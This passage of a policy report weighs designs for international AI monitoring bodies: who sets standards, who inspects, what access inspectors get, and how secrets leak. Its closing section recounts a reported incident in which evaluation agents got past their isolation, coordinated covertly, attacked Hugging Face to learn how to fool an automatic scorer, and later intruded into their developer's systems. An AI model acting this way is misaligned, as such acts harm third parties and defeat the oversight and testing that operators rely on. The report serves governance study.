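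Some European analysts doubt that the organisation's purpose is oversight. One contributor to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, sees it as a way to normalise China's alternative to rights-based AI governance, though one that is so far more aspirational than effective. Another suggests that it may not be mainly a body for setting norms. The agreement's list of functions fits this second view rather well, since more of it is about supplying technology and training than about rules.

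The United States, the EU and India have not joined. Membership is open to every state, subject only to the Council's approval, so these absences reflect politics more than the rules. Ludovika attributes India's absence partly to its interest in the European model of regulation and partly to renewed hostility towards China, since Pakistan is a member and relied heavily on Chinese weapons in its last clash with India. Magliveras doubts that the EU would ever be interested, because it already has a binding law.

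### The call from Bridgetown

Guterres has supported both efforts. He attended the signing in Shanghai and said that every nation needed a seat at the table, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). On 23 November he and Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Xinhua reported more than 250 participants from governments, companies, AI safety institutions, universities and civil society.

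At its close, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework, which he wanted within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it should contain. Some items are fairly uncontroversial, such as common approaches to testing, basic transparency and help for countries that lack the means to apply the framework. The list also includes independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models. Guterres did not specify who would do the evaluating, so it could be the national institutes, private firms or a new agency.

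The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants wanted regional pools of AI chips that poorer countries could share. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and the Finnish minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the earlier call for such control by the leaders of Finland and Norway (Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*).

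A year is very little time for this. The advisory body recommended the scientific panel in September 2024, and the panel published its first report in July 2026, 22 months later. The panel has no powers and the General Assembly created it by consensus, whereas oversight of the leading developers would be far more contentious. The UN is also short of cash. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to persuade governments to keep to the timetable.

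### Many members, few developers

The UN's great advantage is that almost every country is a member. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue in July had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. Rules that affect these countries would be easier to defend if their governments had helped to write them. Leaders' interest has grown, with 135 raising concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

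Breadth also has a technical use. The panel's second brief, published the day before the summit, stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages, because models still perform much worse, and can be less safe, in many of them. American or British evaluators are unlikely to test a chatbot thoroughly in a Caribbean creole. If Veldia's ministry tested foreign chatbots in its national language, it could find failures that developers in California had not looked for, and a UN body could collect such results from dozens of countries.

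However, these would mostly be tests of finished products, whereas an inspectorate would be most useful for examining unreleased models and training runs. A UN vote cannot secure access to those at OpenAI or Anthropic. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, let alone companies, and the United States would refuse to let an international body oversee its firms. WAICO could in principle get access to Chinese developers, but not American ones.

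Their members have some power as customers. Mottley agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a lab's models in an emergency, and said this had to be a condition of the sale. President Macron of France argued in a video message that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before entering a market. A frontier developer could easily do without sales to Barbados, which has fewer than 300,000 people, but would find it much harder to ignore a hundred governments that all required the same independent evaluation before buying a model.

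It is doubtful that these governments would all keep to common purchasing rules. Many of them went to Bridgetown to ask for more chips, more investment and faster access to AI, and WAICO offers help with all three. A country short of computing power will not want to turn away a supplier over a missing certificate, especially if its neighbour is willing to buy. The rules would probably have to begin with an easy requirement, such as prompt reports of serious incidents, which a company could meet without delaying a sale.

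## Should the body that writes the standards also check them?

Proposals disagree about whether the organisation that monitors civilian AI should also write the standards it monitors against. Trager and colleagues would have one organisation write standards, certify states and, on request, monitor firms. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also suggests a single body, which would negotiate safety standards, certify compliance through devices on AI chips, and carry out audits when someone disputes the result. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, where one principle is "Those who set rules do not apply them." The paper is about American organisations that verify AI systems, but this principle could apply anywhere.

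In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) considered the broader question of whether one institution or many should govern AI. They compared centralised regimes, such as world trade, with scattered ones, such as environmental protection. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but a badly designed one might be worse than none because it could block better efforts. The paper covers topics from surveillance to autonomous weapons, so some of its arguments fit monitoring better than others.

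### Why one body might do both

The case for having one body both write and check the standards rests on three claims: inspectors learn which rules fail, one body costs less than two, and states can't pick the more lenient body if there is only one.

Computing thresholds illustrate the claim about learning most clearly. Trager and colleagues point out that a regulator who knows how much computation was used to train a model, and how well it scored on standard tests, can estimate how efficient the training methods were without learning what they were. Suppose inspectors see one developer reach a certain score with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a year later see another reach it with 2 × 10²⁴. Training has become four times as efficient, so the licensing threshold must fall to a quarter of its old level to cover equally capable models. The inspectors are the first outsiders to know this, and if they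 work in the same body as the people who set the threshold, that body can lower it quickly.

But this only shows that the information has to reach the people who write the rules. A separate inspectorate could email them the two figures. Having one body do both jobs helps more when the evidence is confidential, since an inspector may be free to discuss a company's training records with a colleague but not with another organisation.

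Cihon and colleagues note that a central organisation avoids duplicated work and lets poorer countries take part more easily, because each extra forum means more travel and more reports to write. Separate AI organisations would also have to compete for the same few machine-learning experts, whom monitoring needs more than most kinds of diplomacy do. A single organisation would save the expense of a second director and personnel department, but it would save little on inspections, because a week of inspecting a data centre costs about the same whoever employs the inspector.

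Forum shopping means choosing whichever organisation is most likely to give you the answer you want. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted attempts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference. They pushed the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, has led most of the successful examples of forum shopping.

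Forum shopping can rescue a blocked negotiation, but it is hard to think of a similar benefit in monitoring. When arms-control talks stalled in the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban landmines left and wrote the Ottawa Treaty elsewhere. A government or company that picks its own inspector, however, will rarely pick a stricter one. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that could not get a top rating for its securities from one agency would go to another. A second inspector is useful only if it works in addition to the first, as the FAA does alongside ICAO in aviation.

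This makes forum shopping the best of the three arguments for a single monitor, but a weaker argument for putting that monitor inside the standards organisation, because a single inspectorate with no rule-making role would prevent states from choosing their inspector equally well. No design can stop a powerful state from staying out or founding a rival.

Two bodies could also contradict each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments took nearly thirty years to agree on an amendment to phase them down. In AI, a standards body worried about theft might tell developers to delete detailed training logs after a month, while an inspectorate told them to keep the logs for a year. If one body did both jobs, its director could settle the conflict quickly.

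### Why separate bodies might be safer

The most serious objection to the organisation that Trager and colleagues propose is that it would review its own work. If its inspectors have been careless in a state that uses its monitoring service, its certifiers must either report their colleagues' failure or approve a system that doesn't work. Trager and colleagues expect a saving when certifying such states, but this is a warning sign, because the saving presumably comes from accepting the inspectors' work without checking it.

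Accountants have had the same problem. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids American auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would likewise bar AI evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find. They also say the body that accredits evaluators should not do evaluations itself.

However, self-review is a reason to separate monitoring from certification, and has no bearing on who should write the standards. If one organisation wrote the standards and monitored firms while another certified states, there would be no conflict.

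The objection to letting rule-makers inspect is that they may hide it when their own rules fail. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, though the crew landed safely. Accident investigators recommended changes to the door. The FAA, which had certified the aircraft, could have ordered the changes but settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer. In March 1974 the cargo door of another DC-10 came off near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

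Congress made the investigators' board fully independent of the transport department the following year. This separated only the job of finding out why the system had failed; the FAA still writes rules and checks whether airlines follow them. An AI standards organisation could probably inspect firms competently most of the time, but it would be a poor judge of an accident at a firm that had followed all of the organisation's rules.

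If one body both writes the standards and checks them, a dispute over one job can also stop the other. For example, if both jobs depend on the same budget vote, governments that dislike a draft standard can hold up inspections they don't object to. Standards for AI are likely to be contentious. In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil points out that China, Russia and the United States broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, while experts still dispute what the long-term risks of AI are. Nabil therefore opposes a single agency with a broad mandate and would have existing UN bodies deal with AI in their own fields.

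The WTO, which Cihon and colleagues treat as a success of centralisation, has had roughly this problem. Its members negotiate trade rules, and its judges decide whether countries have broken them. The United States complained that the judges were creating obligations that members had never negotiated, and it blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals court could no longer hear cases. A country that loses a case can still appeal, but the court has no judges to hear the appeal.

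Negotiations also get slower as more countries join. Cihon and colleagues note that 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. If an AI organisation could not start monitoring until its members had finished the standards, inspectors might wait most of a decade.

Separating the two roles would not protect inspections from an unrelated political dispute. Russia halted inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022, and suspended its participation the next February, citing Western support for Ukraine. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that Russia and the United States nevertheless said they would stay within the treaty's limits on warheads. Without inspections, though, neither could be as sure that the other was complying.

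Cihon and colleagues' point about lobbying can support either a single organisation or several. A company can influence one organisation more cheaply than several, but having several favours large companies and rich countries, which can afford to send people to every forum. For monitoring, the danger of a single organisation seems greater. AI companies will lobby hard over standards in any case, and if the same director is in charge of inspections, they could use the contacts they have already made to influence those too.

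### What nuclear power and the test ban show

People who want to split up an AI organisation often cite nuclear regulators. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress abolished it and created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission solely to regulate. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted the industry. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, a parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, and in 2012 Japan set up a separate authority. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety already required its members to keep regulation effectively separate from promotion.

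These cases are good evidence against letting a body that promotes an industry also inspect it, but they are no evidence against inspection by the body that writes the rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission both writes safety rules and inspects for compliance, and the reformers left those two jobs together.

The distinction matters for AI because several proposed organisations would also promote the technology. Trager and colleagues suggest that their organisation, or a separate one, should help spread safe AI, and WAICO exists largely to spread the technology. An official who has spent two years persuading a developer to offer cheap access to poor countries is unlikely to welcome evidence that the developer has broken the rules.

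The IAEA both promotes civilian nuclear energy and inspects it. It has done both for almost seventy years without becoming useless as an inspector, which suggests that a conflict of interest can be manageable. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* explains that the IAEA only verifies and reports, while national authorities regulate the safety of nuclear plants. The IAEA's board then judges whether a state has broken the rules, and the paper argues that the results lose legitimacy when great-power politics takes over.

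The CTBTO monitors the ban on nuclear tests, but its member states judge the evidence. Its data centre in Vienna collects and analyses readings from more than 300 facilities, then sends members both the raw and the analysed data. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, the data belong to the member states, each of which makes "the final judgement" on whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. Members don't vote on findings, so no country can block one by winning a vote. However, this also means there is no official answer, and two governments can disagree about the same tremor.

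A government without seismologists can do little with its right to judge the data. CTBTO (2026) describes a programme, National Data Centres for All, that aims to enable all 187 of the treaty's signatories to get the data and analyse it. An AI monitor that left judgments to states would need a similar programme, or small countries would end up repeating the conclusions of the US or Chinese government.

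A bigger obstacle to copying this system is that training records are more sensitive than seismic data, which contains no trade secrets and can be collected from outside a country without its permission. The records of a training run might reveal how to build the model, so a monitor could not send them to 187 governments. It would have to send its conclusions instead, and states would then be relying on the monitor's word more than on the evidence. The CTBTO's division of work would suit facts that are safe to share, such as how many chips a country has, much better than the details of training.

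### One missed training run, four arrangements

There are more options than having one body write and check the standards or giving each job to a separate body. One organisation could do both but keep the divisions responsible for each separate. A standards organisation and an inspectorate could sign an agreement to cooperate. Many private certifiers could do the checking, supervised by an accreditor. Or governments could set up a monitor now and add standards later.

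| Arrangement | Who starts an inspection | Who receives the finding | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body with internal walls | The home state, by requesting it | The home state and the certification division | The home state penalises the firm; the certification division reviews the state |
| Two bodies joined by an agreement | The inspectorate, under a treaty | The home state and the standards organisation | The home state penalises the firm; the standards organisation reviews the state |
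| Certifiers under an accreditor | The firm, by hiring a certifier; the accreditor, to check the certifier | The firm and, if it asks, the accreditor | The certifier withdraws the firm's certificate; the accreditor disciplines the certifier |
| Monitoring first, standards later | The monitor, within limits that members have agreed | All member states | Each state, as it sees fit |

Suppose Veldia, the invented country with one frontier developer, now has a small regulator and an international certificate. In March the regulator visits a data centre and finds nothing wrong. In June an international monitor compares the centre's electricity use with its customer records and discovers an unlicensed training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the licensing threshold. The developer has broken the law, and the regulator has missed it.

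#### One body with internal walls

Under Trager and colleagues' design, the monitor is in the building only because Veldia asked for help with its larger sites. The monitoring division tells the ministry, which fines the developer. It must also tell the certification division, which approved Veldia's regulator and must then consider whether it should have noticed the weakness. The people who write standards would hear about the case quickly and, if the members let them, could within weeks require data centres to report electricity use.

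Trager and colleagues put certification and monitoring in separate divisions and suggest that the governing body could elect the staff of each for limited terms. This arrangement would stop the head of monitoring from giving orders to the certifiers. But both divisions would still answer to the same governing body, which might prefer to deal with an embarrassing mistake quietly. The organisation could hire outside reviewers to certify any state that used its monitoring service. This would remove most of the conflict of interest, but also much of the saving that Trager and colleagues hoped for.

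#### Two bodies joined by an agreement

A treaty-backed inspectorate does not need Veldia's invitation to inspect. It reports the run to the ministry and to the standards organisation, which decides whether Veldia keeps its certificate, subject to any appeal. In theory, this arrangement handles the case best because neither organisation has to judge its own work.

Much would depend on the agreement between the standards organisation and the inspectorate. The standards organisation will want to see the electricity records before it punishes a country, but the inspectorate may have promised to keep them secret. The test-ban treaty offers a rough model for such agreements. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the organisation must use the expertise of other bodies, such as the IAEA, and the conference of member states must approve all but minor arrangements. This requirement keeps governments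 in control, but it also gives them another opportunity to block cooperation.

The standards organisation might also do little or nothing about a finding, as happened when the FAA did too little about the DC-10. American law now requires the transport secretary to reply in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the accident investigators. An AI agreement could require the same of the standards organisation and make its replies public. The organisation could still refuse to act on a finding, but it would have to explain why.

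#### Certifiers under an accreditor

Forestry has more layers of oversight. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) writes standards for responsible logging. According to Trager and colleagues, more than forty certification bodies audit forests and timber companies against those standards, and a single accreditor, Assurance Services International, audits the certification bodies. Certified wood looks the same as uncertified wood, so auditors also follow it from one certified company to the next. Customers will pay more for labelled wood, which gives companies a reason to want the audit.

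Parts of such a chain are appearing in AI. Kalkar and colleagues report that California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate organisations as qualified to verify AI systems, though the law does not require developers to use them. Kalkar and colleagues also want the designating body to check samples of the evaluators' work, some chosen at random and some in response to complaints, and to stop giving new work to evaluators who repeatedly perform badly.

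The chain would work poorly for the run in Veldia. A developer that hides a training run from its regulator will not hire a certifier to examine it, so whoever certifies the data centre would have to discover it. That certifier could withdraw the data centre's certificate, and the accreditor could suspend any other certifier that had missed the run earlier. But nobody in the chain certifies governments, so there would be no obvious body to tell that Veldia's regulator had failed unless the designers added one.

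Forty certifiers could cover far more companies than one inspectorate, and losing one would not bring down the system. But companies could again shop for the most lenient certifier, which is why it matters that a single body accredits them all. Trager and colleagues mention a certification scheme for farm-feed additives that has several accreditors. A similar arrangement in AI might let a lenient certifier seek out a lenient accreditor. Accreditation seems sensible for checking large numbers of ordinary AI products, but poorly suited to finding a training run that someone wants to hide.

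#### Monitoring first, standards later

If governments set up a monitor before they agree on standards, Veldia has no international certificate to lose. The monitor can report that a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations took place and isn't in Veldia's register of licences. Each member then decides what to do. The EU might ask the developer for documents before letting it sell in Europe, while a neighbour that depends on Veldia's data centres might say nothing.

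That avoids waiting for the standards, though it looks weak, and there is a precedent for setting standards later. In 1977 European governments began a joint programme, known as EMEP, to measure air pollution crossing their borders. They signed a general convention in 1979, and in 1985 many of them promised to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30%. By then, eight years of shared measurements had made it harder for a government to deny that its pollution was reaching its neighbours. *International AI Institutions* lists EMEP among examples that deserve more attention and calls the wider regime particularly adaptive.

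The test-ban organisation is only a partial precedent. According to CTBTO (2025), the treaty's signatories set up a preparatory commission in November 1996, which has run the monitoring system provisionally while the treaty is not yet in force. But the signatories had already agreed to ban all nuclear explosions, so the staff knew what to look for. An AI monitoring body without standards would have to decide for itself which training runs were worth reporting, which is a small piece of rule-making. Its members could limit this discretion by agreeing on a short list of facts to collect, such as the size of each large run and whether the home state had licensed it.

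*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an even smaller body, which would read AI organisations' answers about who controls their systems and say publicly whether the answers hold up. It would not regulate, test models or write standards, and it would dissolve if no laboratory or fund had taken part after two years. A larger monitor could adopt a similar clause. Cihon and colleagues warn that an ineffective institution can block better ones, and mention expiry dates among the ways to keep institutions open to reform. If Veldia and its neighbours founded a monitor in 2027 and no country with a frontier developer had joined by 2029, closing it would be better than letting governments cite it as proof that AI was being monitored.

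## What the monitor may see and whom it may inspect

Separating the people who write the rules from those who check compliance achieves little if the checkers can't see anything useful. Their legal mandate must specify whom they may inspect, what can trigger an inspection, what a company must show them and how quickly, and what they may publish.

### What the mandate has to settle

Most proposals use computing power to decide whom to cover. The 2023 thresholds, for example, were 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 chips for a data centre. A firm that buys access to someone else's model and turns it into a team of hacking agents might stay below both. Trager and colleagues point out that systems built on top of a large model can have very different abilities from the model itself and also need regulation.

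Inspections can be scheduled or prompted by an event. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does both. Wasil and colleagues describe its routine inspections, its challenge inspections and its fact-finding missions, which look into alleged violations. The AI proposals mostly call for a check when a developer begins a large training run. That isn't enough, because a model can cause harm months after training, or during a test that nobody thought worth declaring.

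The access itself can be quite narrow and still be useful. Under the START I nuclear treaty, American and Russian inspectors kept a round-the-clock watch on certain of each other's facilities. They could examine any vehicle or container big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. Inspectors at a data centre's loading bay could count AI chips in much the same way without learning what the chips were computing. (The later New START treaty dropped the permanent watch, which Wasil and colleagues think may have been because of its cost.)

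Whatever access the monitor is given, companies must be obliged to provide it. Before the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, OpenAI chose to give the European Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission's spokesman said that from August the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

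Nuclear inspectors can often wait, but an AI monitor would need much shorter deadlines, perhaps a few hours for a company to secure its records and a few days for it to let inspectors in. According to Krawec, states that have accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol must report under it once a year, though they can volunteer information every month. A developer can finish a training run in a month, and the attack on Hugging Face took about three days.

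Private evaluators negotiate the terms of publication with each company, and those terms usually let the company redact something. A treaty could let the company propose redactions but have someone else, such as a judge with a security clearance, decide on them. The monitor should at least be free to publish its conclusion and state how much of the evidence it is withholding.

### Matching the access to the question

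| What the inspector gets | Question it can help to answer | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | Has the company made the plans and promises that the rules require? | Release dates and business plans |
| Data-centre records | How much computing power did a customer use, and when? | The size and timing of training runs |
| Queries to the model | What can the model do for an ordinary user? | Abilities the company has not announced |
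| The model's parameters | What could the model do if a thief removed its safeguards? | The model itself |
| Training records | Why does the model behave as it does? | Methods that a rival could copy |
| Agents' logs and transcripts | What did the model do in a particular incident? | Security weaknesses and customers' data |

More intrusive access doesn't always give a better answer. An inspector with a model's complete parameters would struggle to work out how much computation went into it, but the data centre's billing records would give a fair estimate. Regulators still need such estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that none of the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States had an independent technical way to check the computing figures that developers report.

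*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having access to a system and being able to verify claims about it. An inspector can have plenty of access and still verify little. For example, a company might let an inspector put thousands of test questions to a model through a chat window without proving that it is the model the company sells.

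A sensible mandate would start with the least intrusive access that could answer the inspectors' question, and let them ask for more if the answer didn't make sense. Inspectors checking whether a training run exceeded the licensing threshold would need chip records but not the model's parameters. Finding out why a model had learned to deceive its testers would probably require training records, which are among companies' most closely guarded information.

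### How secrets could get out

Trager and colleagues describe two kinds of leakage. Inspectors may learn algorithms, ways of preparing data or the settings of a training run, and take that knowledge with them. A monitor may also store data that a thief could copy on site or by hacking.

Some of these secrets are small enough to remember. Trager and colleagues give the example of an improved algorithm that makes training ten times as efficient. A rival who learned it could get the results of a 10²⁶-operation run with 10²⁵ operations. A former inspector would still know the algorithm despite having signed a confidentiality agreement, and might later work for a competitor.

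Published standards could also reveal secrets. If the monitor suddenly cut its licensing threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ operations, developers would guess that somebody had found a tenfold improvement in efficiency and start looking for it.

Stored data is already at risk. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models from a researcher's badly secured application and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR didn't notice because it was used to running huge tests.

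In May, hackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords, possibly to gain access to frontier models. Around the same time, a flaw in a METR website made it possible in principle to read unpublished test data, including some data from private models that had been put in the wrong database. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

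METR, whose work is technical, already kept its most sensitive material, such as details of how companies train their models, behind internal barriers. An international monitor holding secrets from every frontier developer would be a far more attractive target, including for intelligence services. Its best protection would be to hold as little as possible, with inspectors reading records on the company's premises and taking away only their conclusions.

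### The national firewall and its price

The national firewall that Trager and colleagues propose would avoid most of the problem, because the leading firms would answer only to their own national regulators. A developer may well tell its own government things it would never tell foreign inspectors.

However, the international auditors would have to certify the American regulator without seeing much of what it had seen, even though that regulator would matter most to everybody else. A firewall can also block bad news as well as trade secrets. If the regulator found that a leading model had deceived its testers, it could withhold the finding on the grounds that the details would reveal how the developer had trained the model.

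Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could sometimes recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but they accept that this might persuade fewer governments. For example, if the United States asked every country to stop using a certain training method and refused to explain why, Chinese officials would probably suspect that it wanted to slow their companies down.

They also consider smaller clubs of friendly countries, which would share more with each other and trust each other's judgement more readily when they couldn't share. Such a club could work well for, say, Britain and the United States, but like Belfield's agency of American allies, it would leave out China.

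Too much secrecy is also dangerous. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and Wasil and colleagues note that it failed to detect the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which defectors exposed. No trade secrets leaked through inspections, but the convention's other members were unaware of the threat.

### What the IAEA did to protect intelligence

After the Gulf War of 1991 revealed hidden nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA decided to consider information from national intelligence services. Governments feared that sharing this information would expose their spies and methods. The agency had staff sign nondisclosure agreements, let only a few people see the material, punished breaches of confidentiality and improved its physical and computer security. Governments could also brief the director general and a few chosen staff in private. The agency kept its own ability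 to check what governments told it.

In a 2019 article that Trager and colleagues cite, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued that these measures led states to share more intelligence with the agency. (Carnegie also co-wrote the proposal for an International AI Organization.) Their argument is encouraging because it suggests that an international body can earn a reputation for keeping secrets.

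But those governments were mostly sharing information about another country's weapons programme, and they wanted the IAEA to act on it. An AI developer would be sharing its own methods, and its home state might gain nothing by allowing this. Confidentiality rules would remove one objection, but they would not give the state an incentive to agree. Trager and colleagues themselves expect that technologically leading states will sometimes refuse to share even with such protections.

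### Two warnings from Iraq

Khidhir Hamza, a scientist who worked on Iraq's bomb programme before he defected, wrote in 1998 that Iraq had used its membership of the IAEA to get technical help and learn how inspections worked. His account is doubtful because some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons proved wrong. But similar suspicions are widespread, and Trager and colleagues mention a belief that states have used the agency to discover technological secrets.

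A government could try the same thing with an AI monitor by getting one of its engineers a job as an inspector. Most members would gain little from learning a training method, because they lack the chips to use it. The worry is about the few countries that have both large data centres and developers trying to catch up.

The other warning concerns a powerful state. In the 1990s a UN commission, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq for chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes, using staff on loan from governments. Iraq often accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence officers had worked undercover on the inspection teams. By then the inspectors had left Iraq. The UN replaced UNSCOM that December, but inspectors did not return until November 2002.

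The IAEA's confidentiality rules would not have prevented this, because the officers were passing information to the government that had sent them. An AI developer would fear the same from an inspector from a rival's country. Vetting staff carefully and letting the company examine any equipment inspectors bring in would help. Even so, one proven case of spying could give every government that disliked inspections an excuse to end them.

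### Checks that reveal less

Engineers are trying to reduce this risk with methods that let an inspector check what they need to and learn little else. Some of these methods already work in a basic form. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are and lists cloud companies' existing records among those a regulator could use now. These records show how many chips a customer used, for how long and with how much electricity, but not the customer's code or data.

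Software can also distinguish AI training from other work by signs such as power use and network traffic. In tests it was 95% accurate across ten types of model. Suppose a data centre ran 1,000 jobs in a month, of which 20 were training runs, and the software was wrong about 5% of each kind. It would catch 19 of the training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Inspectors could use such results to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone. The tests also assumed a cooperative operator, and nobody has systematically tested the software on jobs that someone has tried to disguise.

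Reliable reports from the chips themselves are further off. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, already counts its own operations, but the counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. One proposed design would give each chip 10,000 small security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, so space on the chip isn't the obstacle.

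Nobody has built a working version of these chips yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If manufacturers started in January 2027, inspectors could begin relying on the chips sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

The paper recommends a standard closer to the IAEA's, under which tampering with the meters need not be impossible but must leave evidence. A seal on a nuclear container doesn't stop a theft, but inspectors have a reason to ask questions if they find it broken.

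These tools can mostly show where chips are and roughly how heavily they are being used. Reuel and colleagues listed private access to training data and the verification of computing workloads among the field's unsolved problems. To answer most questions about what a model has learned or done, a person still has to examine material the company would rather not show.

### Where civilian AI ends

Most of these proposals would leave military systems out, but the boundary between civilian and military AI is not obvious. Trager and colleagues' definition of civilian AI excludes AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes, but elsewhere they write that the distinction depends on the context in which people use the technology.

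The two tests give different results for a commercial model that an army uses. The model is civilian under the first test, because a company built it for general sale, but military under the second, because the army is using it. The same model would be civilian under both tests when a bank uses it. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If military use were enough to exempt a model, the American government could probably exempt most of the country's frontier models.

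The first test therefore works better for inspection. The monitor could examine how a company trained and tested the general model, but not the army's prompts or any version the army had adapted for its own use. A government could still abuse this rule by formally taking charge of a commercial project, so the mandate should define "direct authority" narrowly, perhaps limiting it to projects that the state both ordered and keeps for itself.

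A data centre that serves both civilian and military customers is harder to monitor. Suppose that the army of Veldia, the invented country whose larger data centre has 4,000 AI chips, rents 1,000 of them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the army's share could carry out about 10²⁴ operations in a month, enough to reach the 2023 licensing threshold. If those chips were completely exempt from inspection, they could be used for the kind of training run that inspectors were supposed to find.

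Under nuclear safeguards, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, but it must keep the IAEA informed of how much it has withdrawn, and inspections resume when the material returns to civilian use. Veldia could likewise declare that its army has 1,000 chips until June. Inspectors would count those chips and check that no cables linked them to the rest, without asking what the army used them for.

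The chemical weapons treaty lets a host protect unrelated secrets during an inspection by covering equipment or logging off computers. Covering a rack would be fine in Veldia, but logging off the computers would often remove what the inspectors had come to see. A shared data centre would therefore probably need separate halls for its military customers.

A count of chips would stop the exemption from growing unnoticed, but it would not show whether the army was training something dangerous. A civilian monitor may not be able to do more than this.

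### Who investigated the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of these powers, because outsiders were given access to investigate it and described that access unusually fully. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, some of which turned out to be impossible. Agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

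The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when the company cut off the attackers' access. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a worried customer. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents had carried out the attack, and said so publicly on 21 July.

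OpenAI ran the main inquiry itself. It brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Hugging Face investigated its own side with help from outside forensic specialists, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Although Hugging Face was the victim, it had no obvious right to OpenAI's records. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had to ask OpenAI for the agents' traces on social media, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*.

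Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, carried out the most independent inquiry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they spent six days at OpenAI, starting on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack ended. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

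That is impressive access for volunteers, but OpenAI set its limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about events from 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information outside the inquiry's scope and terms. However, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted it.

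The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied most of the rest, and the investigators revised their account substantially. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it.

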